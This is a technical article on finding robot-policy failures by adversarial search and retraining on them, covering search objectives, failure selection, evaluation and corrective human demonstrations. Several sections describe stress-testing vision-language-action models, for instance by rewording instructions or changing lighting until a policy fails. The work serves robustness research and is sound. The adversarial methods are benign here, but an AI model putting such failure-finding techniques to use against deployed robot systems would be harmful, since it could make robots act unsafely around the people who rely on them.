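# Retraining Robot Policies on Failures Found by Adversarial Search

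## The retraining loop and what it is meant to achieve

A robot policy is the trained model that turns a robot's observations, and often an instruction, into actions. Manipulation policies control arms and grippers, and many fail when something minor in the scene changes. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes policies learned from demonstrations as extremely brittle to lighting, visual distractors and object locations. It adds that the weak points depend unpredictably on the specifics of training, so an engineer cannot simply list the failures in advance. One response is to run an automated search for conditions in which the policy fails, after which engineers retrain the policy on the failures it finds.

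### How a robot policy learns

The observations are usually camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The policy uses them to compute a short sequence of movement commands. The robot carries out some or all of these commands, and the policy then computes the next sequence using new camera images. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, writes the policy as a conditional probability, $p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l)$, which is the probability of each sequence of the next $k$ actions given the current observation $o_t$ and an optional instruction $l$.

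Most manipulation policies start from imitation learning, and its standard form is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control (teleoperation), and the recording pairs each observation with the action that the person chose. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l)$$

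This formula does not measure whether the robot finishes the task. A policy can match its demonstrations closely and still go wrong. If a grasp lands a centimetre off, the resulting image is unlike any in the recordings, so the next action is a worse guess and the error grows. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the robot's own execution, which can change the distribution of situations in which its predictions have to hold. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds such policies, reports that demonstrations alone easily get a robot to succeed about half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

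In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task, a reward signal scores the attempt (often 1 for success and 0 for failure), and training makes the actions that led to reward more probable. Training aims to maximise the expected discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. This needs no demonstrator, but it does need many attempts and a reliable way to tell success from failure, so much of it happens in simulators. People also combine reinforcement learning with learning from demonstrations. For example, Physical Intelligence's recipe begins with demonstrations, adds corrections from a human coach and then lets the robot improve from its own attempts.

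A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has learned how images and text relate from large collections of both. *Look Before Acting* (2026) divides a typical VLA into a visual encoder that extracts features from the camera images, a language-model backbone that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into actions. Pretraining supplies far more knowledge of objects and words than robot recordings contain, but the recordings themselves are narrow. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, point out that LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, has only one instruction per task. In their example, a VLA succeeds when given the instruction "push coke can" but misses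 the can when given "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a policy that picks up a cup and sets it on a tray succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts under the white lamps of the laboratory where people recorded its demonstrations. The engineers first freeze the policy, meaning they stop all training, so that every failure they collect comes from the same model. Then they run the search, which can vary the colour and brightness of a lamp and the position of the cup. Each combination of settings gives a scenario, which is a test case that fully specifies the scene, objects, lighting, starting state, disturbances and instruction. After a few hundred simulated attempts, the search converges on strong blue light, under which the gripper closes beside the cup in nine of ten attempts.

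The engineers first select which of these failures to use for training. If the lamp is so dim that the cameras record a black image, no policy could do the task, and fifty nearly identical shades of blue add little to one. The failures they keep show where the policy goes wrong but not what it should have done, so someone or something has to supply a correct example. A person can teleoperate the arm under blue light, which gives a corrective demonstration. If the recording starts after the gripper has missed and shows the arm returning to where it can finish the task, it is a recovery demonstration. The engineers then retrain the policy, usually on a mixture of the new recordings and the nominal data, which are the demonstrations it first learned from, so that it does not get worse under white light as it improves under blue. Then they test the new policy and may repeat the process.

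Published versions of the loop differ in where the correct behaviour comes from. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, use no demonstrator. They look for scenarios in which the policy fails often but not always, keep the shortest successful run from each, add 10% of the original training data and retrain the policy on this mix with behaviour cloning. Srikanth and colleagues pair existing demonstrations with the instructions whose wording caused failures, since the movement that pushes a can is the same whatever the can is called. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for object shapes that defeat a policy and retrain it on those shapes with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

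The blue lamp example is realistic. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) shone a coloured spotlight on the simulated workspace of SmolVLA, a small VLA. Its success rate on one set of LIBERO tasks fell from 81.2% to 15.4% with random spotlight settings, and to zero with settings found by a search. Random settings caused most of the drop, so the case for using a search in this instance depends on the last 15.4 percentage points. On a physical arm, a light found by the same search reduced the success rate for picking up a red ball from 67.5% to zero in 40 attempts.

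### The search as a minimisation

Write $J(\pi, s)$ for the expected success of policy $\pi$ in scenario $s$. Since an attempt either succeeds or fails, this is simply the probability that it succeeds. The search holds $\pi$ fixed and looks for

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s \in S} J(\pi, s),$$

the scenario, among an allowed set $S$, in which the policy does worst. Goel and colleagues state their search in this form; Zhao and colleagues use the failure rate, $1 - J$, and look for high values.

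Without the allowed set $S$, the search has trivial answers, such as switching off the lights or moving the cup out of reach. Goel and colleagues allow only physically plausible deformations of the original object. Zhao and colleagues move objects around, which can make an instruction false, so they add a repair step. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has put the two far apart, the repair shifts them by the smallest amount that makes "next to" true again. Srikanth and colleagues allow only instructions that still describe the same task.

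No one can compute $J$ directly either, so researchers usually estimate it as the share of successes in a handful of attempts. Zhao and colleagues make four attempts per scenario, so their estimate can take only five values, and a scenario may look worse or better than it is. They also deliberately depart from the formula. A true minimum would often be a scenario with no successes, which would leave their method nothing to copy, so they give the search no reward for such scenarios. Because a single worst case makes a poor training set, they reward the search for finding many different failures.

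Four kinds of optimizer do most of the work in this literature:

- Evolutionary search tries a batch of scenarios, keeps the ones that hurt the policy most and generates the next batch from them; Zhao and colleagues use it over 25 numbers that describe object positions, camera, light and colours.
- Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next promising setting, as Watanabe and colleagues did over 300 trials with six properties of a spotlight.
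- A reinforcement-learned adversary is a second policy that acts by changing the scene and earns reward when the robot fails, the approach of Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*.
- A language model, or a vision-language model that also receives an image of the scene, can propose variations in words and build new ones on those that worked, which is how Srikanth and colleagues arrive at their instructions.

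None of these searches needs access to the policy's internal gradients. Knowing whether each attempt succeeded is enough, though some use more information. Majumdar and colleagues predict the effect of a new condition without having the robot attempt the task in it. Their system edits images of the normal scene to show changes such as different lighting, and an anomaly detector fitted to the policy predicts how far success would drop. Over more than 500 hardware trials, the predicted and real success rates differed by less than 0.19 on average, which is accurate enough to rank conditions but coarse for judging a modest improvement.

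The search procedure is the whole method for finding failures. It consists of the perturbation types it may vary (families of changes, such as lighting, object shape, camera position or wording), an optimizer, an objective, a budget and a judge of failure. The same optimizer will return a different set of failures if the judge or the budget changes.

### Five ways to measure success

Suppose the cup policy now succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts under the blue light that used to make it fail. It may have become more robust, or it may have learned to pass the search that produced its training data, for instance by no longer using colour. The central question about the loop is which of these happened. A single success rate cannot answer it, but five measurements together can narrow it down.

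| Measurement | Scenarios in the test | What a rise alone shows |
|---|---|---|
| Success on found failures | Failures of the original policy that went into retraining | Retraining repaired the cases it used |
| Success on held-out failures | Failures of the original policy from the same search, kept out of retraining | The repair reaches unseen cases of the same kind |
| Success under renewed search | Scenarios that the same search procedure, run again from scratch, finds against the retrained policy | Failures within reach of this procedure have become rarer or milder |
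| Success under independent search | Scenarios that a search with no part in producing the training data finds against the retrained policy | The gain extends beyond the search that supplied the data |
| Nominal performance | Ordinary, unperturbed conditions | The policy does its ordinary task better |

For the two searches against the retrained policy, a "rise" needs a baseline: the same search, with the same budget, against the original one.

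Success on the failures found by the search is the easiest result to improve, and it mostly checks that training worked. Goel and colleagues retrained a plug-insertion policy on one deformed plug along with the normal one, and its success rate on the deformed plug rose from 25% to 87.8%. With a printed copy of that plug on a real arm, the success rate rose from 22.5% to 90%, so the gain is not an artefact of the simulator. They conclude that the method improves robustness without overfitting, but the reported tests cannot show that it avoids overfitting, because every deformed plug in them was also used in training.

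Held-out failures supply the missing cases, which for the cup policy would be blue-lit scenes that the engineers found but left out of retraining. Zhao and colleagues reserve 20% of their failing scenarios. On these, the success rate of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, rose from 38.0% to 81.8% after retraining. Memorising individual training scenes could not explain so large a gain unless the reserved scenes were close copies of them. With π0-FAST, a related model, the same method raised held-out success only from 54.8% to 56.1%.

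Held-out failures are still weaknesses of the old policy. Retraining may have opened new ones, and the old list cannot contain them. For a retrained policy $\pi'$ and any old failure $s$ in the allowed set,

$$\min_{s' \in S} J(\pi', s') \le J(\pi', s),$$

so success on old failures can only overstate how the new policy does at its worst. A renewed search attacks $\pi'$ directly. If it now returns green light where it used to return blue, the engineers have moved the problem. If it comes back with little, the policy is harder to break by changes to the lamp and the position of the cup, and no one has yet tried a taller cup or a shifted camera.

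The value of an independent search as a test of the retrained policy depends on how much it differs from the original search and how thoroughly it looks for failures, since a weak search finds few failures in any policy. Zhao and colleagues also evaluated the retrained π0.5 on scenarios from a plain evolutionary search that looked for failures without regard to variety. Success on these scenarios rose only from 55.0% to 58.0%, compared with a gain of almost 44 percentage points on scenarios from their own search. This is a weaker test than a fully independent search, because both searches varied the same 25 numbers and the evolutionary search was run against the original policy rather than the retrained one, but it shows how much the choice of test scenarios can matter.

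The main reason to measure nominal performance is to check whether retraining has lowered it. A rise in nominal performance alone is welcome but doesn't show whether the policy has improved under blue light. The plug policy that gained so much on its deformed plug dropped from 96% to 87.5% on the normal one, although a second policy, retrained on a different plug, stayed at 96%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, π0.5's nominal performance fell from 98.4% to 95.6%, and π0-FAST's fell seven points while its performance on held-out failures rose by only one.

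## Choosing which failures to train on

A search produces a list of scenarios, each with a success rate estimated from a few attempts. The list is rarely fit for retraining in full, with correct behaviour obtained for every scenario, because an optimizer rewarded for making the robot fail will return whichever failures are easiest to find.

Many of the failures found by adversarial search will be near-duplicates. Zhao and colleagues ran a plain evolutionary search for comparison, and its scenarios clustered around the few configurations that caused the most failures. The policy retrained on such a set often moved a real arm's gripper to the same wrong place, to the lower right of the bowl it was meant to grab.

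Other scenarios will be impossible, or so hard that nobody can tell whether they are possible. Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing settings uniformly from the whole permitted range, 800 scenarios at a time with four attempts in each. For π0-FAST, none of the 800 produced both successes and failures. A success rate of zero doesn't show whether a better policy could have done the task.

Some scenarios are possible but implausible. Srikanth and colleagues cite the instruction "spot the red and white can lying flat and push it with precision", which describes the task correctly, though hardly anyone would say it to a robot.

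Some failures on the list are not real failures. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, tested a scripted pick-and-place controller on simulated industrial arms and stopped every attempt after 15 seconds. Timeouts made up 38.1% of one arm's failures, and a timeout doesn't show whether the robot was stuck or just needed another second. Chance produces false failures too. If a policy's true success rate in a scenario is 90%, the probability that it fails at least once in four attempts is $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$, so about a third of such scenarios would look like weaknesses. If the true rate is 10%, all four attempts fail about 66% of the time and the scenario looks impossible. Rerunning the chosen scenarios before training on them takes little effort and can catch both errors.

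### Scoring by success rate

The simplest rule is to train on the scenarios with the lowest success rate $p$. This suits an engineer who cares about the worst case, but it ranks impossible scenarios first. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried the rule on simulated robots that learn to drive through cluttered maps. It worked well when they removed unsolvable maps beforehand and poorly when they left them in. When all the maps are solvable, ranking by $1-p$ amounts to ranking by regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the policy's own. A program can check whether a map has a path to the goal, but manipulation has no check that simple.

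Their preferred rule favours scenarios near the boundary between success and failure, which they score by

$$p(1-p).$$

A scenario in which the policy succeeds with probability $p$ scores $p(1-p)$. The score is $0 \times 1 = 0$ if the policy never succeeds, reaches its maximum of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ if it succeeds half the time, and is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ if it succeeds nine times in ten. The usual justification is that $p$ is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room left for improvement. The score is also the variance of a single success-or-failure outcome, so it is highest for scenarios in which the policy is least consistent.

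By default, Rutherford and colleagues draw 5,000 random maps, keep the 1,000 with the highest scores, and train on batches that are half these maps and half new random ones. In the single-robot version, the resulting policies did about as well on average across all solvable maps as policies trained only on random maps, and clearly better on the maps where each policy was weakest. This is good evidence for the score, though the policies were learning navigation from scratch, which is a different task from repairing a trained manipulator.

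The justification also assumes that the policy learns from its own attempts. If a person will demonstrate the task, the policy can still learn from a scenario with $p = 0$, and the boundary score discards the failures for which a demonstration would help most. The choice of score should therefore depend on where the correct behaviour will come from. Zhao and colleagues need a success to copy, so they most value scenarios with one success in four attempts. Srikanth and colleagues use $p(1-p)$ to steer the search away from extreme, unrealistic wording. Kim uses a band instead of a score, concentrating later tests where the success rate is between 30% and 70%, but does not retrain on the results.

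### Diversity, plausibility and frequency

Scoring each scenario separately doesn't filter out near-duplicates. If fifty shades of blue light all give $p = 0.5$, all fifty get the top score. The remedy is to divide the possible failures into categories and keep the highest-scoring from each.

The categories can be defined by people or derived from the policy. Srikanth and colleagues define eight styles of instruction, including slang, rare vocabulary and needless adverbs, and keep one instruction per style. Zhao and colleagues record the activity inside the VLA just before its first action, compress it to two numbers, and use a 100 by 100 grid of those values as the categories. A scenario earns reward by exceeding a threshold that rises as its cell accumulates severe failures. Another shade of blue that produces the same internal response therefore earns little, while a milder failure in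 an empty cell can earn more. The compression keeps only about half of the variation, so some scenarios that produce different internal responses will share a cell. Both methods cover a wider range of failures but make the selection less severe overall, because a minor weakness may take the place of a second example of a serious one.

A simulator can partly check plausibility by applying rules. *F4R* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a robot's failures in simulation and varies them to make training scenarios. The system rejects variations that break the meaning of the task, start with objects in collision, place them outside the workspace or make the task infeasible. It also stays close to the original failure by changing the variables that seem to have mattered and keeping the rest almost fixed. These rules don't test whether a robot would ever encounter the scene. Majumdar and colleagues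 have people judge that by listing plausible changes before the system ranks them, but this method can't find weaknesses that aren't on the list.

Frequency in use gives yet another ranking. If $q(s)$ is how often scenario $s$ comes up, it contributes failures in proportion to

$$q(s)\,(1-p(s)).$$

Suppose one in ten of the cup policy's attempts takes place at dusk, when it succeeds 70% of the time, and one in a thousand takes place under strong blue light, when it succeeds 10% of the time. Per thousand attempts, the policy would fail an average of 30 times at dusk and 0.9 times under blue light. Blue light would come first if conditions were ranked by lowest success rate, but dusk would come first if they were ranked by number of failures. If a failure under blue light could injure someone, blue light might come first even though it is rare.

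Estimating $q$ is difficult. The number of times a scenario appears in the search results can't be used, because it reflects what the optimizer was rewarded for. The estimate has to come from records of the robot at work, which a team may not have before deployment. *F4R* starts from failures that had occurred, but it weights each accepted failure equally, regardless of frequency or severity.

### RoboMD: learning which failures matter

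In RoboMD, which Sagar and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, a learned model does the choosing. The starting point is a limited set of recorded attempts under known changes, such as a red table or dimmer light, each labelled as a success or a failure. One network processes the camera image, another processes a short description of the change, and a further layer combines them into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. Training arranges the embeddings by outcome. For two attempts at distance $d_{ij}$, part of the loss is

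$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} d_{ij} & \text{if both succeeded or both failed,} \\ \max(0,\, m - d_{ij}) & \text{if the outcomes differ,} \end{cases}$$

which pulls attempts with the same outcome together and pushes the others apart until they are at least a margin $m$ away from each other.

A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning with PPO, then searches this space for failures. The robot does not move during this stage. For each point the search policy proposes, the system looks up the nearest recorded attempt and assumes the same outcome. The search policy receives a reward for reaching failures, which is smaller if the point is far from any recorded attempt, and a penalty for repeating itself. The result is a probability distribution over changes, which serves as a ranked list of likely failures.

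The search therefore takes very little compute, but some of the failures are guesses. Given one success and one failure, the searcher ranked the failure as more likely to fail 80.7% of the time on average over three tasks, compared with 50% for chance. Its reported accuracy on changes absent from its training data ranged from 61% to 80%.

Sagar and colleagues then retrained a policy that lifts a cube, using the failures at the top of the list.

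| Data used for retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Size of data |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 67.91% | – |
| Failures selected by RoboMD | 92.83% | 1.29 GB |
| 3 failures | 75.41% | 1.29 GB |
| 5 failures | 81.25% | 2.15 GB |
| 6 failures | 64.76% | 2.58 GB |
| All failures | 85.48% | 9.00 GB |

In the main comparison, retraining on 1.3 GB of selected data gave 92.83% accuracy, against 85.48% with 9.0 GB. These accuracies cover 21 changes to the lifting task: four cube colours, four table colours, three cube sizes, two table sizes, four robot colours and four kinds of lighting. Sagar and colleagues describe no held-out set, so the figures seem to combine success on found failures with success under changes that the policy could already handle. They show that retraining repaired known weaknesses with little data, but not that the repair extends to changes outside the 21,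 such as a new table colour.

The baseline is also unclear. Sagar and colleagues attribute the 85.48% to retraining on "randomly selected failures" in the text, but label it "all failures" in their table. The dataset sizes suggest the table is right. One failure takes up 0.43 GB, so 9.0 GB would hold about 21 failures, which matches the number of changes in the test. In that case the larger set should already contain the selected failures, and it is odd that adding more relevant data made the policy worse. Perhaps the amount of training was fixed, so the policy got less practice on each change when there were 21 of them.

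The comparison at equal size is more informative. Training on three failures that also filled 1.29 GB brought the policy to 75.41% accuracy, about 17 points below RoboMD's selection. Selection may well explain that gap, but there is no account of how the three were picked. The gap is also hard to interpret because it comes from two single runs, and neighbouring rows differ by almost as much. Going from five failures to six lowered accuracy by more than 16 points, to below where the policy started.

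### More failures for the same budget

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, use a learned model too, but keep running the VLA as they search. Their surrogate is a small classifier (a decision tree or a random forest, which averages many trees) that predicts from an object's type, position and orientation whether the VLA will fail to pick it up. After each simulated attempt they retrain the surrogate on all the results so far. In one version, they generate a batch of random scenes, sort them by distance from the scenes already tested and run the first one that the surrogate expects to fail. In the other, they run the scene with the highest value of

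$$\alpha\, p_{\text{fail}} + (1-\alpha)\, d,$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted probability of failure and $d$ is the scaled distance from earlier scenes. The weight $\alpha$ grows from near zero to 0.85 as the budget runs down, so the search explores first and exploits what it has learned later.

With 200 scenes per run, ten runs per method and seven objects, the VLA GR00T-N1.6 failed in 35.6% of scenes under random testing. Choosing scenes only for their distance from earlier ones gave a failure rate of 36.5%, and the best surrogate-guided version gave 65.3%. The gain over random testing was 23.3 percentage points for EO-1 and 19.7 for π0, but only 2.2 for OpenVLA, which already failed in 95.3% of random scenes. For GR00T-N1.6, the failures found with surrogate guidance also covered slightly more of the possible behaviours than those from random testing. The decision tree was more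 likely than the random forest to concentrate on one cluster.

Kanwal and colleagues did not retrain any policy. GR00T-N1.6's success rate dropped from 64.4% to 34.7% because they tested the same model on harder scenes. The surrogate saves testing time, since random testing would need about 370 scenes to find the roughly 131 failures that the guided search finds in 200. That matters on a physical robot and much less in a fast simulator. Finding out whether those failures also make better training data would require retraining one copy of a policy on them and another on failures from random variation.

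### How much of the gain comes from the search

Few robot studies compare retraining on the worst failures with retraining on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 trajectories in each of the three conditions that their system ranked worst out of twelve (blue light, a blue background and a changed table height) and retrained the policy on them. Success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under other colours of light and background, for which they had collected no data. They did not retrain a second copy on the same amount of data from three randomly chosen conditions, and the improvement under other colours suggests that such a copy might have done quite well.

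In *Fail2Progress* (2025), data generated to resemble a robot's observed failures led to 86% success on average, compared with 48% for data with randomized objects and surroundings. The gap widened from 31 percentage points with three objects to 46 with seven. This supports targeting failures, but the robot had already encountered these failures, so the result does not show what an adversarial search would add. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares retraining with adversarial, random and no disturbances to the robot's actions, and reports the best performance when the training and test conditions match. Whether search or random variation does better can therefore depend on the test conditions.

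Zhao and colleagues come closest to settling the question. They gave random sampling, a failure-only search and their diversity search 3,200 attempts each. For each method, they retrained a copy of each VLA on the successes from the failing scenarios that method found. They then tested every copy on the ordinary tasks and on held-out failures from each of the three methods. The table gives the average success rate over these four sets.

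| VLA | Before retraining | Random sampling | Failure-only search | Diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

The failure-only search did worse than random sampling on two of the three VLAs, while the diversity search beat random sampling on all three, by 7 to 12 points. Each method's average includes its own held-out failures, which favours it. The fairest single test of random sampling against the diversity search is therefore the set of held-out failures from the failure-only search. On that set, the diversity search won by 23 points on OpenVLA-OFT and 9 on π0.5, but lost by 9 on π0-FAST.

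The methods made equal numbers of attempts but produced different amounts of training data. Random sampling stayed close to the default scene and found few failures in the two stronger VLAs, so part of the search's advantage may come from having more examples rather than better ones. The range of the random variation also matters. Zhao and colleagues also retrained a copy of π0.5 on failures from uniform sampling over the whole permitted range. It averaged 75.7% over the four sets, seven points above the narrower random sampling and five below the diversity search. On the failure-only set, it scored 60.2%, slightly above the diversity search's 58.0%.

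By that measure, wide random variation alone accounted for about 60% of π0.5's average gain, and the search accounted for the remaining five points. Uniform sampling produced about 179 usable scenarios for π0.5, but only 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. That was too few for Zhao and colleagues to attempt retraining either of these two weaker VLAs.

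## Collecting corrective demonstrations from people

Once engineers have chosen which failures to train on, they need recordings of correct behaviour in those situations. Recording more ordinary demonstrations does little, because a skilled operator rarely gets into the states in which the policy fails. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings, and found that only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery, in which the operator backs out of a mistake to an earlier, familiar position.

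Recording short human takeovers around failures makes better use of an operator's time than recording more full demonstrations. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compares the two on seven manipulation tasks. After two rounds, the policies trained on takeovers had a higher average success rate, with about 74% less recorded control time.

### How errors compound

Suppose an attempt lasts $T$ steps and a wrong step costs at most 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. For behaviour cloning, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

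$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the expected cost of an attempt by the policy and $C(\pi_E)$ is the demonstrator's.

The policy stays on the demonstrator's path until its first mistake, and the probability of a mistake somewhere in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that mistake, it may be in states that no demonstration covers. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making up to $T$ mistakes in total. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most $T\varepsilon \cdot T = T^2\varepsilon$.

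With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, so every step could go wrong, though the actual number may be lower. A policy that errs with probability 1% at each step and never recovers would spend about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be one. More ordinary demonstrations can lower $\varepsilon$, but they don't show the policy what to do after its first mistake.

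Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The engineers train a first policy on demonstrations and let it run. An expert then supplies the right action for each state the policy reached, and the engineers add these pairs to the data, retrain on everything and repeat. If the policy now has error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states that it visits itself, the bound becomes

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon.$$

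Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To derive the bound, suppose the policy controls the first $t$ steps of an attempt and the expert controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that it errs on that step. Summing over all $T$ steps gives $uT\varepsilon$.

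With the same numbers, $T\varepsilon = 1$, so the extra cost is at most $u$. If the gripper closes beside the cup and an expert needs five steps to try again, $u$ is about 5 and the bound falls from 100 to 5. If the gripper knocks the cup off the table and breaks it, even an expert fails on every remaining step, so $u$ may be close to 100 and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. For such failures, a useful demonstration has to start before the error and show how to avoid it.

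The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because a 1% error rate is harder to reach on the policy's own, messier states than on the demonstrator's. The guarantee that some round of DAgger produces a good policy also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$, and it assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. For robot policies, the bounds explain why corrections help but can't be used to predict how much.

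### Labelling, taking over and adding noise

In the original form of DAgger, the expert labels each state with the action they would have chosen, whether or not the robot carried it out. This works well if the expert is a computer program, like the planner that Ross and colleagues used to label states in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* It works less well with people, who steer by feeling the effect of what they do. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that a person whose commands take effect only some of the time perceives a lag, starts to overcorrect and supplies worse labels.

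HG-DAgger (the HG stands for "human-gated") gives the person full control during corrections. The person watches the policy run, takes over when it seems to be heading for trouble, steers back to a safe state and then returns control. Only the actions taken while the person is in control go into the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on driving past stationary cars, starting from 10,000 recorded actions and adding about 2,000 in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger and behaviour-cloning policies each had one collision, and they left the road once and six times respectively. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data from the car to rank the methods with confidence.

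One problem with taking over is timing. If the operator reacts after the gripper has tipped the cup over, the recording shows how to deal with a fallen cup but not how to avoid tipping it. If the operator reacts too early, the result is close to an ordinary demonstration. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) partly automates this decision with a monitor that compares the VLA's internal features with those from familiar conditions and signals for a takeover when the difference passes a threshold. The monitor then adjusts the threshold using feedback from completed takeovers.

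The switch from policy to operator can also spoil the data. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch between the operator's pose and the robot's can make the robot move abruptly. It treats human interventions as mixed in quality. Hu and colleagues avoid the mismatch problem with a button on a virtual-reality controller. While the operator holds the button down, the robot follows the controller's movement, starting from the pose it had when the button was pressed, so the two poses needn't match. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), on robots with dexterous hands, blends the operator's input with the policy's command. This makes small adjustments easier, but the recorded correction is then partly the policy's output.

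People correct the same error in different ways. If one operator steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a policy that learns the average may go straight into it. Policies that can represent several different movements for one observation handle this better, but they still need more data when corrections conflict.

The most damaging mistake is to train on the whole attempt. Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct, so training on a recording of a missed grasp followed by a rescue teaches the policy both. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends logging the autonomous, human and resumed segments separately, along with the reason for the takeover and both the proposed and the executed actions. It also counts any attempt with a takeover as assisted, even if the robot finishes alone, so that the operator's skill doesn't inflate the policy's success rate.

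*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead adds random noise to the robot's movements while a person demonstrates, so that the attempts go slightly wrong. The person keeps compensating, and the recording pairs each disturbed state with the action the person intended. DART sets the noise to be about as large as the trained policy's error. When a physical robot grasped objects in clutter, its performance was 62% higher on average with DART than with behaviour cloning.

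DART is safer than DAgger because the unfinished policy never has to control the robot. In a simulated humanoid task, DART's noise reduced the demonstrator's total reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the demonstrator. But noise reaches only states near a normal demonstration. If the search finds that the policy fails under blue light, for example, adding noise to demonstrations under white light will not show the policy what a cup looks like under blue light. The person has to demonstrate in the failing scenario, with or without noise.

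### Starting from the failure

An operator can also start from a failure that has already happened. In *ALOE* (2026), a person watches the policy and takes over if it is about to drop or damage something. If the policy fails or runs out of time, the person puts the scene back into the failure state and demonstrates how to finish the task from there.

*FailPoint-X* (2026) makes this procedure more systematic. The exact start of a failure is often hard to identify, so an annotator marks an interval, usually 10 to 40 frames long, from the earliest frame at which the error may have started to a frame by which it has certainly occurred. An operator then takes over from each of ten frames drawn at random from the interval, retrying until the recovery is acceptable. Because some of these frames come before the mistake and others after it, the data can show both how to avoid the mistake and how to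 recover from it. The operator succeeded 88.8% of the time, and 240 of the 242 failures received all ten recoveries. One person did all the annotation and teleoperation, so the data are probably more consistent than a team's would be.

These failures came from ordinary attempts rather than an adversarial search, but the procedure would suit a search in simulation well. A simulator can save the position of every object at every step and restore it for each retry. On a physical robot, someone has to put the cup back on its side in the same place, and the reset is never exact.

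What a demonstration teaches depends on where it starts. If the person starts from the beginning of the scenario, with the blue light on and the arm in its usual position, they demonstrate the whole task under the difficult conditions, and the policy learns to grasp the cup under blue light. If they start from the moment after the miss, they demonstrate a recovery, and the policy learns to try again when it misses, but a policy that has learned only this may still miss every time.

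### Backing up before trying again

Hu and colleagues argue that most corrections omit an important action, returning the robot to a familiar state. In HG-DAgger-style collection, operators tend to continue from wherever the robot went wrong, so the policy has to learn a new skill from an unfamiliar position. In RaC, the operator first brings the robot back to a familiar state and then completes the current step of the task. A heatmap on the operator's screen shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations. The attempt ends when the intervention does, because later steps would start from states produced by a mixture of policy and human actions. The training data include the human segments and any attempts that the robot completed alone, but not the robot's actions before a takeover.

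This should help if backing up is easier to learn than the step itself. The robot can hold a hanger in many acceptable places before trying again, but only a narrow range of movements gets it into the collar. If a step succeeds half the time and the policy can always back out, at least one of three independent tries succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$. In terms of the DAgger bound, the method works where $u$ is small. It can't help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as breaking a cup.

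Using two robot arms, the RaC policy hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on about five hours of data. Hu and colleagues compare this with 75% for an earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, which used 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours by their estimate. With 60 trials, the 95% interval for RaC runs from roughly 66% to 87%, so the success rates are indistinguishable and the main result is the reduction in data. But the two systems used different robots and models, so the tenfold reduction that Hu and colleagues emphasize is less reliable than their own comparison on the same robot, in which RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting full demonstrations.

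RaC also outperformed the paper's version of HG-DAgger. In a simulated assembly task, when operators did not have to back up before correcting, the ratio of recovery frames to correction frames started at 1:3 and fell to 1:10 in later rounds. Under RaC's rule that they back up first, the ratio stayed between 1:1 and 1:2. Policies that made more recoveries also had higher success rates. This is consistent with the recoveries causing the improvement but doesn't prove it, because later policies also had more training data of every kind.

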